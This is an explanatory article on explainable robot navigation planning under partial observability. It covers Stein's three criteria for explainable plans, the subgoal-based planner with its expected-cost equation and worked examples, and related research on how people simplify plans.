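# What makes a robot's plan explainable when part of the world is unseen: nameable choices, explicit consequences and few outcomes

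## Planning in a partly unseen world, and three criteria for explaining the plan

Explainable planning is a field of artificial intelligence and robotics that studies how people can find out why a planner chose one course of action over another. A planner is the part of a robot's software that chooses actions by their expected results. If the robot has a complete map, the planner can work out those results from it. If the robot has seen only part of its surroundings, the planner has to predict what the rest looks like, and an explanation of its choice has to include that prediction.

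Suppose a robot is in a university building that it has never mapped. It must reach an unseen point 100 metres to its left as quickly as possible. Most people would follow the hallway, because classrooms tend to be dead ends. The robot instead enters a classroom, and a person watching asks why it didn't take the hallway.

Gregory Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, proposed three criteria a planner should meet to give a useful answer. They draw on the mathematics of acting under uncertainty and on an argument in machine learning about what it means to understand a model.

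### States, beliefs and expected cost

A state is a description of the world at one moment that contains everything relevant to the decision. For the robot in the building, that means its own position and the whole floor plan, including the parts behind closed doors. An action is something the robot can do, such as rolling forward half a metre or, described less finely, going into the classroom. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation.

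A robot that can't observe the state can't follow a policy that assigns an action to every state, because it doesn't know which state it is in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of an office robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, with some chance that it is on the fifth. Acting as if it were on the most likely floor can go badly, since a lost robot may do better to look for a landmark first. So the robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state, and its policy assigns actions to beliefs.

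Kaelbling and colleagues show how a belief changes using four cells in a row. The third cell is the goal, which the robot recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A command to move east works nine times in ten and otherwise sends the robot west. If a wall at either end of the row blocks the move, the robot stays where it is. At the start, the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three cells other than the goal. It moves east and does not see the goal, so the belief becomes 10% for the first cell, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and the probabilities become 10%, 16% and 74%. If the robot had been in the second cell before that last move, it would very probably have reached the goal, so most of the probability is now on the fourth cell.

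The general rule has the same two steps, a prediction and a correction. Write b(s) for the probability that the belief gives to state s. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

T is the probability that the action leads from s to s′, and O is the probability of the observation once the robot is in s′. The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) consists of the states, actions and observations, T, O, and a function that scores each step. It is the standard mathematical model of acting when the true state is hidden.

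Stein works with a milder version in which the robot knows its own position and perceives its surroundings perfectly within sensor range and line of sight. It is uncertain only about space it has not yet seen.

In navigation, the score is usually a cost such as distance travelled. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. To illustrate this with invented distances, suppose that either the hallway or the classroom leads to the goal, but not both.

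| Robot tries first | If that way leads to the goal | If it is a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom | 80 m | 30 m in and out, then 100 m by the hallway |
| Hallway | 100 m | 120 m there and back, then 80 m through the classroom |

Let p be the probability that the classroom is the way through. The expected distance is 80p + 130(1 − p) metres if the robot tries the classroom first, and 100(1 − p) + 200p metres if it tries the hallway first. If the robot estimates p at 90%, the classroom plan averages 85 metres and the hallway plan 190, so it goes into the classroom. A person who estimates p at 10% gets 125 metres for the classroom and 110 for the hallway, and walks down the hallway. The two expected distances are equal when p is 20%. The robot's arithmetic is correct, and it chooses differently from the person only because it uses a different value of p.

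### Looking further ahead

Two possible floor plans and two choices make for a short calculation. In a real building the robot acts, sees something new, updates its belief and has to choose again, and the cost of the first action depends on how well all the later choices turn out. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, puts this dependence into one line. In words: the lowest expected cost from a belief is the cost of the best next action, plus the average of the lowest expected costs from the beliefs that may follow it. As a formula,

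$$V(b) = \min_{a}\Big[\,C(b,a) + \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

where C(b, a) is the expected immediate cost of action a, P(o | b, a) is the chance of then observing o, and b with the subscripts a and o is the updated belief. The expression in the brackets, usually written Q(b, a), is the expected cost of taking action a now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The planner compares its actions by this number.

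Textbook versions mostly maximise rewards, discounting those that come later. Kurniawati's (2021) review, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, calls the version that minimises cost a Goal-POMDP or Shortest Path POMDP. In this version, the robot tries to reach a belief that gives no probability to any state outside the goal, and to do so at the lowest total cost.

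The equation has no separate category for actions that gather information. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, actions generally both change the world and give the robot information about it. Entering the classroom moves the robot and also shows it whether there is a second door at the back. A planner that solves the equation weighs both effects on the same scale.

The equation is hard to solve because V appears on both sides. To find the value of the present belief, the planner needs the values of all the beliefs that could come next, and then of the beliefs after those. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, represent this as a tree whose layers alternate between the robot's actions and the observations that may follow. With |A| actions and |Z| observations, the number of beliefs at depth D is (|A||Z|)^D. Two actions and two observations give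 about a million beliefs after ten steps, and four actions and ten observations give 102 million after five. Stein notes that a robot may need thousands of steps to reach its goal.

Researchers call this growth the curse of history. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) notes that even writing down an optimal policy can take exponential space. A second difficulty, the curse of dimensionality, arises because the belief needs a probability for every state. If 100 squares of floor are unseen and each may be free or blocked, there are about 10^30 possible floor plans.

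Finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. Kurniawati recalls that most benchmark problems once had fewer than 30 states and still took the best algorithms many hours. The breakthrough was a method that computes good actions for a sample of representative beliefs and ignores the rest, which solved a problem with 870 states in about 50 hours. Later planners have done far better, many of them by searching only from the robot's current belief and by sampling or cutting off branches of the tree. These shortcuts made POMDPs practical for many robots, but they do little to help the person at the classroom door understand the robot's choice. Nobody could read a printout of even a heavily pruned tree, though it might contain the whole reason for that choice.

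### What an explanation of a plan can be

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, gives the general form of these questions as "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil. Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. Eight legs explain why a picture is labelled a spider rather than a beetle, which has six. They don't explain why it isn't labelled an octopus, which also has eight, so the same fact needs a different explanation when the foil changes.

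A question of this form is called contrastive. "Why not the hallway?" is a contrastive question that leaves the fact unstated. Designers of robot navigators have expected such questions for some time. *Why* (2017) describes a system that prepares answers to three questions: why the robot decided as it did, why it did not do something else, and how sure it is. Miller also found that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They select one or two of its many causes and treat those as the explanation.

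In the example, one true answer is that the robot expected to travel 85 metres if it went through the classroom and 190 if it took the hallway. Stein calls this kind of answer obvious and unhelpful, since it applies to every decision made by a planner that minimises expected cost. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the robot to choose otherwise. In this case, the robot would have followed the hallway if it had given the classroom less than a 20% chance of leading to the goal, but it gave 90%. Someone who knows university buildings can see at once that the 90% is the mistake. Because "contrastive" describes the question and "counterfactual" the answer, a contrastive question can also have an answer that isn't counterfactual, such as the comparison of 85 metres with 190, though that doesn't answer it very well.

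The source of an explanation also matters. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) treats a planner that explains its decisions from its own internal model as the most basic case. If a person can understand the variables the planner uses, the planner is interpretable by design and can explain a decision by reporting those variables directly. A post-hoc explanation instead comes from a separate method after the decision, and the system it explains may be opaque.

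Post-hoc methods let an engineer build whatever performs best and work out how to explain it later. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, grants this advantage but also shows the risk, using a system in which one model chooses actions and a second, trained on explanations from human players, generates the reasons. Those reasons may sound plausible and still misdescribe what the first model did. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, raise a related worry about methods that fit a simple model to a complicated one. The simple model may be reliable close to the decision in question but misleading elsewhere, and the person who receives it often cannot tell where it stops being reliable. Lipton adds that human explanations may well be post hoc too, because people may decide and explain through different processes.

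Most well-known explanation methods were developed for classifiers, programs that take one input and return one label. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview presented at the AAAI-26 conference, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue that a sequence of decisions raises problems that a single classification does not. One common method, feature attribution, scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Applied to a robot's camera image, it might show that the classroom's door frame influenced the robot's choice to go there. It would not show how entering the classroom would help the robot reach its destination, or what the robot planned to do if the room had no other exit.

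Baier and colleagues also separate three things that a person may want explained. The first is the robot's sequence of decisions and what led to it, for instance why the classroom comes before the hallway. The second is the algorithm, which mostly interests technical users. The third is the environment as the robot represents it, including any mismatch with the real building. Unlike a classifier, which is finished once it returns a label, a robot carries out its plan over time and may drop it halfway. If the robot stops at the classroom door and turns back, the person has a new question, and the answer is probably something the robot saw a second earlier.

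### Three meanings of transparency

A planner is interpretable by design if people can understand how it works. Lipton found that authors who call a model interpretable mean several different things, and he distinguished three notions of transparency. He was writing mainly about supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, and he deliberately excluded robots and other agents that act over time.

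Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person, given the input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that people can't disagree much about what it means. A model's size therefore matters more than its type. Lipton argues that a very deep decision tree, or a linear model with a huge number of inputs, can be less transparent in this sense than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes the size of the model from the work needed for one prediction, since a prediction from a large decision tree may require following only a short path from root to leaf.

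Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a medical decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model whose inputs nobody can interpret is not decomposable. Lipton warns that even when every part has a sensible label, the labels may be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

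Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model learns. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep neural networks had no comparable guarantee when Lipton wrote.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a linear model with ten thousand inputs trains predictably, but no person could work through it by hand.

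### The criteria

Stein took Lipton's notions as a starting point and adapted them to a robot that relies on learning to plan through unseen space. The resulting criteria are these:

1. The choices open to the planner should reflect how a person with the same information might describe their own decision. "Enter the classroom" and "follow the hallway" qualify, while "turn left by five degrees instead of ten" does not.
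2. High-level planning should use a model and explicitly consider what each action may lead to in the future. That includes the different ways in which an action could add to the cost and change the robot's belief.
3. A small number of quantities that people understand should be enough to express the consequences of an action, above all an action that enters unseen space.

Stein describes the first criterion as a prerequisite for decomposability, the second as consistent with algorithmic transparency, and the third as a matter of simulatability. The second connection is the weakest, because Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe how a model learns, while the criterion is about how a planner chooses.

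The criteria are design requirements. Stein arrived at them by adapting Lipton's categories and by reflecting on how people seem to explain their own choices, for example by listing the places a hallway might lead. They do not come from experiments that measured how well people understood a robot's explanations. Stein's own experiments ran in simulation, and he left studies with human participants to future work. He did have a working planner to check against the criteria. Stein, Bradley and Roy (2018) had built it three years earlier, in *Learning over Subgoals for Efficient Navigation of Structured, Unknown Environments*, to make robots travel shorter distances.

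## A planner that chooses which unexplored region to try first

At any moment, a robot in an unfamiliar building has only a few ways out of the space it has already seen, such as a classroom door or the far end of a hallway. Learning over Subgoals, a 2018 planner by Stein and colleagues, compares these ways out and chooses which to try first.

### From the map to the next movement

The robot's map is a grid in which each cell is free, occupied or unknown. *Comparison of Model-Free and Model-Based Learning-Informed Planning for PointGoal Navigation* (Li, Debnath and colleagues, 2022) adapts the planner to a robot with a camera and uses cells of five by five centimetres. A frontier is a boundary where free cells touch unknown cells, and the planner joins neighbouring boundary cells into a single frontier. If the robot has passed a classroom without looking inside, there would typically be one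 frontier at the classroom door and another where the hallway runs beyond the range of the sensors.

Each frontier gives the planner one subgoal, which is to go there and explore what lies beyond. This is a high-level action, meaning that the planner treats it as one choice, however many small movements it takes. The planner allows for only two outcomes: either the robot finds a way to the goal, or the region is a dead end and the robot turns back.

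At every time step, the robot goes through the same cycle:

1. It adds what its sensors have just revealed to the map and finds the current frontiers.
2. A neural network estimates three subgoal properties for each frontier: the chance that the region beyond leads to the goal (P_S), the expected cost of reaching the goal if it does (R_S), and the expected cost of exploring and turning back if it does not (R_E).
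3. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, computes the distances through mapped space from the robot to the frontiers and from one frontier to another.
4. The planner combines these numbers into an expected cost for each subgoal and chooses the cheapest.
5. A lower-level planner plots a path to that frontier, and the robot makes one short movement along it. For the robot of Li and colleagues, this meant rolling 25 centimetres forward or turning by 30 degrees.

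Choosing a subgoal commits the robot only to the next short movement. If the robot looks through the classroom door and sees a bare back wall, the next planning cycle starts from an updated map, and the hallway may now be the better choice.

Poor estimates can make the journey longer, but they can't prevent the robot from arriving. Once the robot has fully explored a region, that region has no frontier left, so the robot eventually has no wrong regions left to try. In *Improving Reliable Navigation under Uncertainty via Predictions Informed by Non-Local Information*, Arnob and Stein (2023) describe this as a guarantee that the robot will reach the goal if a route exists. Li and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on an accurate map and reliable low-level driving.

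### The cost of trying a region

The planner computes the expected cost of a subgoal with a shortened version of the Bellman equation:

$$Q(b,a) = D(b,a) + P_S(a)\,R_S(a) + \big(1-P_S(a)\big)\Big[R_E(a) + \min_{a'} Q(b',a')\Big]$$

Here b is the current belief and a is the subgoal being evaluated. D is the distance through mapped space to the frontier, which the robot has to travel whatever it finds there. With probability P_S the region leads to the goal, and the robot travels a further R_S to reach it. Otherwise the robot travels R_E to explore the region and return to the frontier, and then has to choose another subgoal. The minimum is the expected travel distance for the best remaining subgoal. It is computed from b′, the belief after the failure, in which the robot is at the frontier of a and the region beyond is a dead end.

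The full Bellman equation averages over every observation that might follow an action. Bradley, Pacheck and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning for Temporally Extended Tasks in Unknown Environments*, show how to reduce that average to a few terms. They sort all the beliefs that could follow into two classes, one in which the action succeeded and one in which it failed. P_S is the total probability of the first class. D + R_S is the average cost within that class, and D + R_E is the average cost within the other. The expected cost of the action itself is therefore

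$$D + P_S R_S + (1-P_S)R_E$$

This step loses no accuracy, because the average over all outcomes equals the weighted average of the two classes. The planner does approximate what follows a failure. A real robot would leave the classroom with a detailed map of the desks and walls, but the planner omits these details and represents every way of failing by the single belief b′, so it never has to predict what the room looks like.

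Since success ends the journey, only failure leads to further choices. A complete plan is therefore just a list of regions in the order in which the robot will try them. For an order a₁, a₂ and so on, repeated use of the equation gives

$$Q = \sum_k \Big[\prod_{j<k}\big(1-P_S(a_j)\big)\Big]\Big[D_k + P_S(a_k)R_S(a_k) + \big(1-P_S(a_k)\big)R_E(a_k)\Big]$$

D_k is the distance from the robot's previous stop to the k-th frontier. The product is the probability that every earlier region was a dead end, so later regions usually add little to the total.

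The number of possible orders still grows quickly. Like the 2018 planner, the one in *Learning Augmented, Multi-Robot Long-Horizon Navigation in Partially Mapped Environments* (Khanal and Stein, 2023) limits how many subgoals it considers at once, in this case to seven. A computer can easily compare the 5,040 orders in which one robot could try seven regions. A person can read the resulting plan, which is something like "classroom, then hallway".

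### The classroom and the hallway

In Stein's example of the robot that enters a classroom, the robot estimates a 90% chance that the classroom leads to the goal and a 75% chance that the hallway does. The distances below are invented.

| Subgoal | D | P_S | R_S | R_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | 5 m | 0.9 | 80 m | 10 m |
| Hallway | 10 m | 0.75 | 100 m | 60 m |

The two frontiers are 15 metres apart. The calculation also needs somewhere to stop, so suppose that the last region left always leads to the goal. If the robot tries the classroom first, the expected cost is

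$$5 + 0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times (10 + 15 + 100) = 5 + 72 + 12.5 = 89.5 \text{ m}$$

The bracket describes what happens if the classroom is a dead end. The robot spends 10 metres exploring it and returning to the door, walks 15 metres to the hallway frontier and travels another 100 metres to the goal. This happens only one time in ten, so it adds 12.5 metres to the average. If the robot tries the hallway first, the expected cost is

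$$10 + 0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times (60 + 15 + 80) = 10 + 75 + 38.75 = 123.75 \text{ m}$$

The robot enters the classroom, because that plan is 34.25 metres shorter on average.

*Improving Reliable Navigation under Uncertainty with Non-Local Information Informed Predictions* (Arnob, 2023) reports that the planner avoids the classroom in this situation when its network predicts that the room is probably a dead end. If the classroom has a 10% chance of leading to the goal and everything else is unchanged, the expected distance is 125.5 metres when the robot tries the classroom first and less than two metres shorter when it follows the hallway, so it follows the hallway. The difference is small because the classroom is close and takes only ten metres to check. A robot that looks into an unpromising room may therefore be making a sensible choice, and P_S alone would not explain it.

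The two probabilities can add up to more than one because both regions might lead to the goal. If a person knows that there is only one way through, finding a dead end in the classroom makes the hallway certain. The planner's estimates for the hallway, however, stay the same whether or not the classroom turns out to be a dead end. In the example, the remaining route becomes certain only because of the assumption about the last region.

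That assumption has little effect here. Without it, there is a 2.5% chance that both regions are dead ends, whichever the robot tries first. The expected distance before any further search is 88.5 metres for the classroom plan and 122 metres for the hallway plan. Allowing for a further search adds 2.5% of that search's distance to each figure.

### Where the estimates come from

The robot can measure D on its map, but the three subgoal properties concern space it has never seen. Li and colleagues report that the 2018 planner used a simple neural network that took local laser scans as input. In his 2021 version, Stein used a panoramic camera image taken when the frontier first appeared, and the positions of the goal and the frontier relative to that image. A camera can pick up cues that a laser scan misses, such as the green path on the floor that marks the way to the goal in one of his simulated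 mazes.

Researchers train such a network by sending a simulated robot through buildings for which they have complete maps. Arnob and Stein describe the procedure, which follows the one from 2018. At each step, a program uses the complete map to check what lies beyond every frontier. If there is a route to the goal through the unseen space, the program labels the frontier with a P_S of 1 and records the route's length as R_S. Otherwise, it sets P_S to 0 and records a value for R_E.

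The labels for P_S are all 0 or 1, but the network learns to output probabilities. Suppose 100 frontiers in the training buildings look alike and ten of them lead to the goal. Training penalises confident errors heavily, and the output with the smallest total penalty is 0.1. P_S is therefore roughly the fraction of similar-looking places in the training buildings that led to the goal. If classrooms in those buildings often connect two hallways, 90% could be a reasonable estimate for a classroom, but it would be misleading on a campus where classrooms don't connect hallways.

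R_E has the loosest definition of the three because the distance a robot must travel to recognise a dead end depends on how it looks around. Arnob and Stein approximate this distance as a round trip to the farthest reachable point beyond the frontier. Li and colleagues reduce the unseen region to a skeleton of its passages and compute the length of a tour that visits every part of the skeleton and returns. In a region with many side rooms, the tour can be much longer than the round trip, so two robots using these different definitions could correctly report different values of R_E for the same dead end.

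### What the planner assumes

The planner needs perfect local perception, with no mistakes about the space in view. Bradley and colleagues point out that the division into success and failure depends on this. If the sensors could miss a door, the robot could search a region, find nothing and still not know whether the region was a dead end.

The model also assumes that once the robot has tried a subgoal, it has seen everything beyond that frontier and has a definite answer. In practice, the robot constantly replans and may leave a region half explored, but the calculation doesn't include that outcome.

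Finally, the model assumes that unseen space contains no loops, so each frontier leads to its own separate part of the building. A classroom with a back door onto the same hallway breaks this assumption, because the classroom frontier and the hallway frontier then lead to the same place. Stein says that the assumptions of complete exploration and no loops are untrue in general. Where they fail, the estimates may no longer measure what their names suggest.

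The equation has so few terms because of these assumptions. If regions could overlap or remain half explored, the planner would have to track what each attempt revealed about the others, and the number of possible futures would grow again.

### The 2018 result and the gains since then

Stein and colleagues compared their subgoal planner with an optimistic one, which plans the shortest path to the goal as if all unseen space were empty. An optimistic robot tends to enter every room that lies in the direction of the goal. In simulations of real floor plans, the subgoal planner lowered the expected cost of the journey by 21%. Bradley's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Navigation of unknown environments using high-level actions* (2019), gives the same figure for distance travelled. Stein and colleagues also ran the planner on real robots and called the results promising.

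Khanal and Stein later found a similar gain in experiments with a single robot in simulated offices. The robot travelled an average of 207 metres with the optimistic planner and 160 metres, or 23% less, with what is essentially the 2018 planner. A robot with the complete map needed 129 metres.

The gain depends on whether the network receives the information it needs. Arnob and Stein built a simulated environment in which the robot starts in a red or a blue area and later comes to a fork with one red hallway and one blue. The hallway that matches the starting area's color leads to the goal, but the robot cannot see that area from the fork, so a network that uses only local observations cannot tell which hallway is right.

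The solution was to turn the partial map into a small graph, with nodes at intersections, dead ends and subgoals. A graph neural network passes information between connected nodes, so what the robot saw at the start can influence the estimates at the fork. The equation and the three subgoal properties stayed the same. The planner was tested at the fork, in a set of parallel hallways where only rooms of one colour connect to the next hallway, and in simulated university buildings. The table gives the average journey length.

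| Planner | Fork (grid cells) | Parallel hallways (grid cells) | University buildings (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 303 | 206 | 45.0 |
| Subgoals, local information only | 323 | 236 | 47.9 |
| Subgoals, graph network | 205 | 141 | 40.8 |
| Complete map | 205 | 108 | 31.8 |

With local information only, the subgoal planner did worse than the optimistic one in all three environments. The local network in these tests received only a few features, such as the type of space at the frontier and the distance to the goal, and no images or laser scans, so this is not quite a failure of the 2018 planner. But it shows that the equation doesn't guarantee an advantage. In the university buildings, the graph network cut the distance traveled by 9.3% compared with the optimistic planner.

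The graph network also makes the value of P_S harder to explain. The robot can still say that it chose the red hallway because P_S was high, but P_S may have been high because of the colour of a floor that neither the robot nor the person asking can see from where they are standing.

Li and colleagues also kept the three properties and changed only the input, using a map labelled with object types. They scored planners by how often the robot reached its goal, with a deduction for detours. On error-free maps, the subgoal planner scored 74.7% and the optimistic planner 70.5%. When the robot built the map from its own sensor data, mapping errors lowered both scores to about 60% and nearly eliminated the difference.

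### Versions with different variables

Other extensions changed the variables themselves. Bradley and colleagues wanted a robot to carry out tasks with several stages, such as finding a fire extinguisher and then going to the fire. An action in their planner combines a frontier with the next stage of the task, and P_S is the chance of completing that stage beyond that frontier. They write R_F, the cost of failure, in place of R_E. Because completing a stage doesn't end the task, their equation needs a term for future costs after success as well as after failure:

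$$Q = D + P_S\Big[R_S + \min Q_{\text{success}}\Big] + (1-P_S)\Big[R_F + \min Q_{\text{failure}}\Big]$$

The plan then branches at every step instead of being a list of places, and the planner has to sample the branches because there are too many to compute. Each action still has three understandable numbers, but an explanation of the whole plan would have to follow both branches at each step.

Khanal and Stein's planner works similarly for a team of robots. Each choice assigns a subgoal to every robot, and the team chooses again as soon as any robot learns whether its region leads to the goal. The planner predicts which robot will finish first by comparing D plus the smaller of R_S and R_E for each robot. With the numbers from the example, one robot would learn whether the classroom leads to the goal after 5 + 10 = 15 metres, while another would need 10 + 60 = 70 metres to learn the same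 about the hallway. The planner therefore considers two possible outcomes for the classroom, and in both the second robot is five metres past the hallway frontier. This requires one new variable, the set of subgoals known to lead to the goal.

In the simulated offices, two robots averaged 145 metres with this planner and 168 with an optimistic one. With three robots, this planner's average rose slightly to 149 metres. Khanal and Stein attribute the increase to limited computing time, because performance improved when they let the planner sample 100,000 possible futures at each step instead of 15,000.

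A robot that is mapping a building has no goal to find, so there is no P_S. For this task, *Learning-Augmented Model-Based Planning for Visual Exploration* (2022) replaces the three properties with an estimate of how much area lies beyond a frontier and two estimates of the distances involved in exploring it. *Active Information Gathering for Long-Horizon Navigation Under Uncertainty* (Arnob and Stein, 2024) returns to the search for a goal and adds a learned value of information. The original equation has no such term because, in it, trying one region never changes the estimates for the others.

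Arnob, Merlin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search*, took the method into homes. Their robot has a map and knows where the furniture is, but it doesn't know which shelf or table holds the mug it needs. Places to search take over the role of frontiers, and the only learned quantity is the probability that the object is in a given place. The robot can calculate the other costs from the map:

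$$Q = R_{\text{move}} + R_{\text{search}} + P_{\text{found}}\big[R_{\text{pick}} + R_{\text{deliver}}\big] + (1-P_{\text{found}})\,Q_{\text{next}}$$

R_deliver is the cost of carrying the object to where the task requires it. There is no need for R_E, since the robot knows in advance what it costs to search a shelf. (In a related system, Paudel, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection*, obtain the probabilities from a language model.)

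Arnob and colleagues then wrap the entire search in a single action called "find", with Q as its cost. An ordinary task planner, which assumes that every action works, can treat "find the mug" like any other step and decide which object to look for and when, while the uncertainty stays inside the action. The two search costs can explain why the robot looked for the mug before the coffee, and the probabilities can explain why it tried the shelf first.

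Over 200 simulated searches for a single object, this method's search cost was 59.9% lower than that of always searching the nearest unsearched place. Arnob and colleagues also had a real robot find and deliver a water bottle and a phone. In one arrangement, the robot searched two places and finished in 174 seconds, while a robot that always tried the nearest place searched all nine and took 311. When the bottle was on a desk and the phone on a couch, both unlikely places according to the training data, the robot went to the kitchen first and did slightly worse than the simpler methods.

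## Choices that people can name

A robot crossing a large building makes thousands of small movements, and a person could ask about any of them. Stein argues that the answers are rarely informative. If someone asks why the robot turned left by five degrees instead of ten, the true answer reveals almost nothing about where the robot is going, because it could make either turn on the way to the classroom or to the hallway. "Why the classroom?" is a better question because it compares two different journeys, and the person asking probably has an opinion about which is shorter.

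Stein's argument is about long journeys, and it doesn't cover everything people want to know about a robot. Someone the robot has just brushed against in a hallway may care a lot about a five-degree turn. In the subgoal planner, the lower-level planner sets that turn, so an explanation in terms of regions to explore won't include it.

The criterion is that the planner's choices should reflect how a person with the same information might describe their own decision. This is weaker than requiring the choices to reflect how a person would make the decision, since people may describe a decision in terms that played no part in it. The person is also limited to the robot's information. If they had only its grid of free and occupied cells, they would see a gap in a wall, and would need the camera image to call it a classroom.

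### Where high-level actions and their names come from

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, compare the robot's problem to that of a hungry student who tries to reach a restaurant by planning every footstep. The standard remedy is to package many small actions as one, called an option. An option has three parts: a policy that controls the robot's movements, an initiation set of states in which the robot may start the option, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, the robot may start the option "enter the classroom" wherever a clear path leads to the door, the policy drives it through the doorway, and the option ends once it is inside. The engineer who writes an option will normally name it, but the name is not one of the three parts, and the robot would behave the same way if the option were called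 "option 7".

A symbolic operator describes an action by what must be true beforehand and what the action changes. In an example from Konidaris and colleagues, the operator OpenDoor requires DoorUnlocked and DoorClosed to be true, and it makes DoorClosed false. A planner can chain such descriptions, so if the door is locked, it searches for another action that makes DoorUnlocked true.

To use these symbols on a real robot, somebody has to connect them to sensor data. Konidaris and colleagues define a symbol as a name for a set of states, together with a test the robot can run to check whether its current state belongs to the set. The symbol AtTable13, for instance, needs a test of whether the robot is close enough to one particular table. A designer or a learning program has to decide how close counts as "at the table", because the robot's sensors don't supply that boundary.

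Frontiers come from the geometry of the map, so the robot can compute them without knowing what kind of place it is looking at. Li and colleagues point out that frontiers are specific to navigation with two-dimensional maps, so a robot with a different kind of task needs another source of choices. For example, the household robot of Arnob, Merlin and colleagues chooses among pieces of furniture that might hold a missing object.

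| High-level action | What defines it | Where a name would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Option | A policy with conditions for starting and stopping | The engineer, if an engineer wrote it |
| Symbolic operator | What must be true before, and what changes | The person who wrote the description |
| Frontier | A boundary between free and unknown cells | A separate program that recognises places, if there is one |
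| Place to search | A known piece of furniture | The word for that furniture |

### The fit with decomposability

Stein makes the modest claim that the first criterion is a prerequisite for decomposability, and this seems right. If the planner's choices were turns of a few degrees, sensible labels on everything else would not help much. But Lipton's definition of decomposability covers every part of a model, and the subgoal planner meets it only partly.

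The equation passes because its distances, its probabilities and the steps that combine them all have plain meanings. The neural network that supplies P_S, R_S and R_E fails because its individual weights have no meaning that a person could grasp. Stein acknowledges that the link between the images and the estimates remains opaque. A person can follow how an estimate of 90% leads the robot to enter the classroom, but not how the network got that estimate from a picture of the door.

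Lipton also says that humans have none of the three forms of transparency, so people's descriptions of their decisions are an uncertain model for a planner. Psychologists can partly check those descriptions by comparing them with what people do.

### Evidence on how people divide up a task

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied which details people take into account. In their first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through twelve mazes on a screen. Each maze had seven movable obstacles in a new arrangement. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

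Ho and colleagues compared the ratings with a model of an ideal planner that has limited mental resources. The model scores a simplified picture of the maze, c, by

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here π_c is the plan that looks best in the simplified picture, U is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the picture. Each step in the maze takes away one point, so an obstacle is worth including if ignoring it would add more than about one step. The model predicted which obstacles people reported noticing.

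Ho and colleagues ran further tests to check whether people simply remembered what they had looked at or passed. They designed mazes with obstacles that mattered for the plan but lay far from the best route, and asked participants which of two obstacles had been there. One control group of 88 people saw the same patterns without planning a route, and another of 80 followed a trail of crumbs along a path that someone else had planned. The model still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for the answers of both groups. In another version, participants revealed hidden obstacles by hovering over them with the mouse, and the model predicted which ones they would inspect.

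This is good evidence that people plan with a reduced picture of the world. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) adds a model of how such a picture could form, in which people add objects only when a mental simulation is about to use them. But neither result shows that people plan with nameable actions. The model of Ho and colleagues keeps the actions as single moves on a grid and simplifies only the obstacles.

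Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, come closer to Stein's criterion because they asked people for intermediate goals. Their theory is that people choose such goals to make planning easier. Someone going from work to an unfamiliar post office might first head for a café they know, because the route from there is easier to work out. The theory scores planning from place s to place z as

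$$R(s,z) = \sum_{\pi,t} P(\pi,t \mid s,z)\,\big[-|\pi| - t\big]$$

where |π| is the length of the route and t is the time the search took. The sum averages over the routes and times that a given search method may produce. A good intermediate goal lowers the combined cost over all the trips a person might need to make.

To test this, Correa and colleagues had each participant learn a network of eight connected locations by making 60 short trips through it. They used 30 different networks and analysed the 806 of 952 finishers whose routes were efficient enough. They then asked participants to name a location they would visit on the way from A to B and later, for the same trips, which location they would set as a subgoal. The two questions produced nearly identical patterns of choices, with a correlation of 0.98. The best predictor of the answers was how often a location lies on the shortest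 paths between other locations. In a building, doorways and junctions would score highly on that measure.

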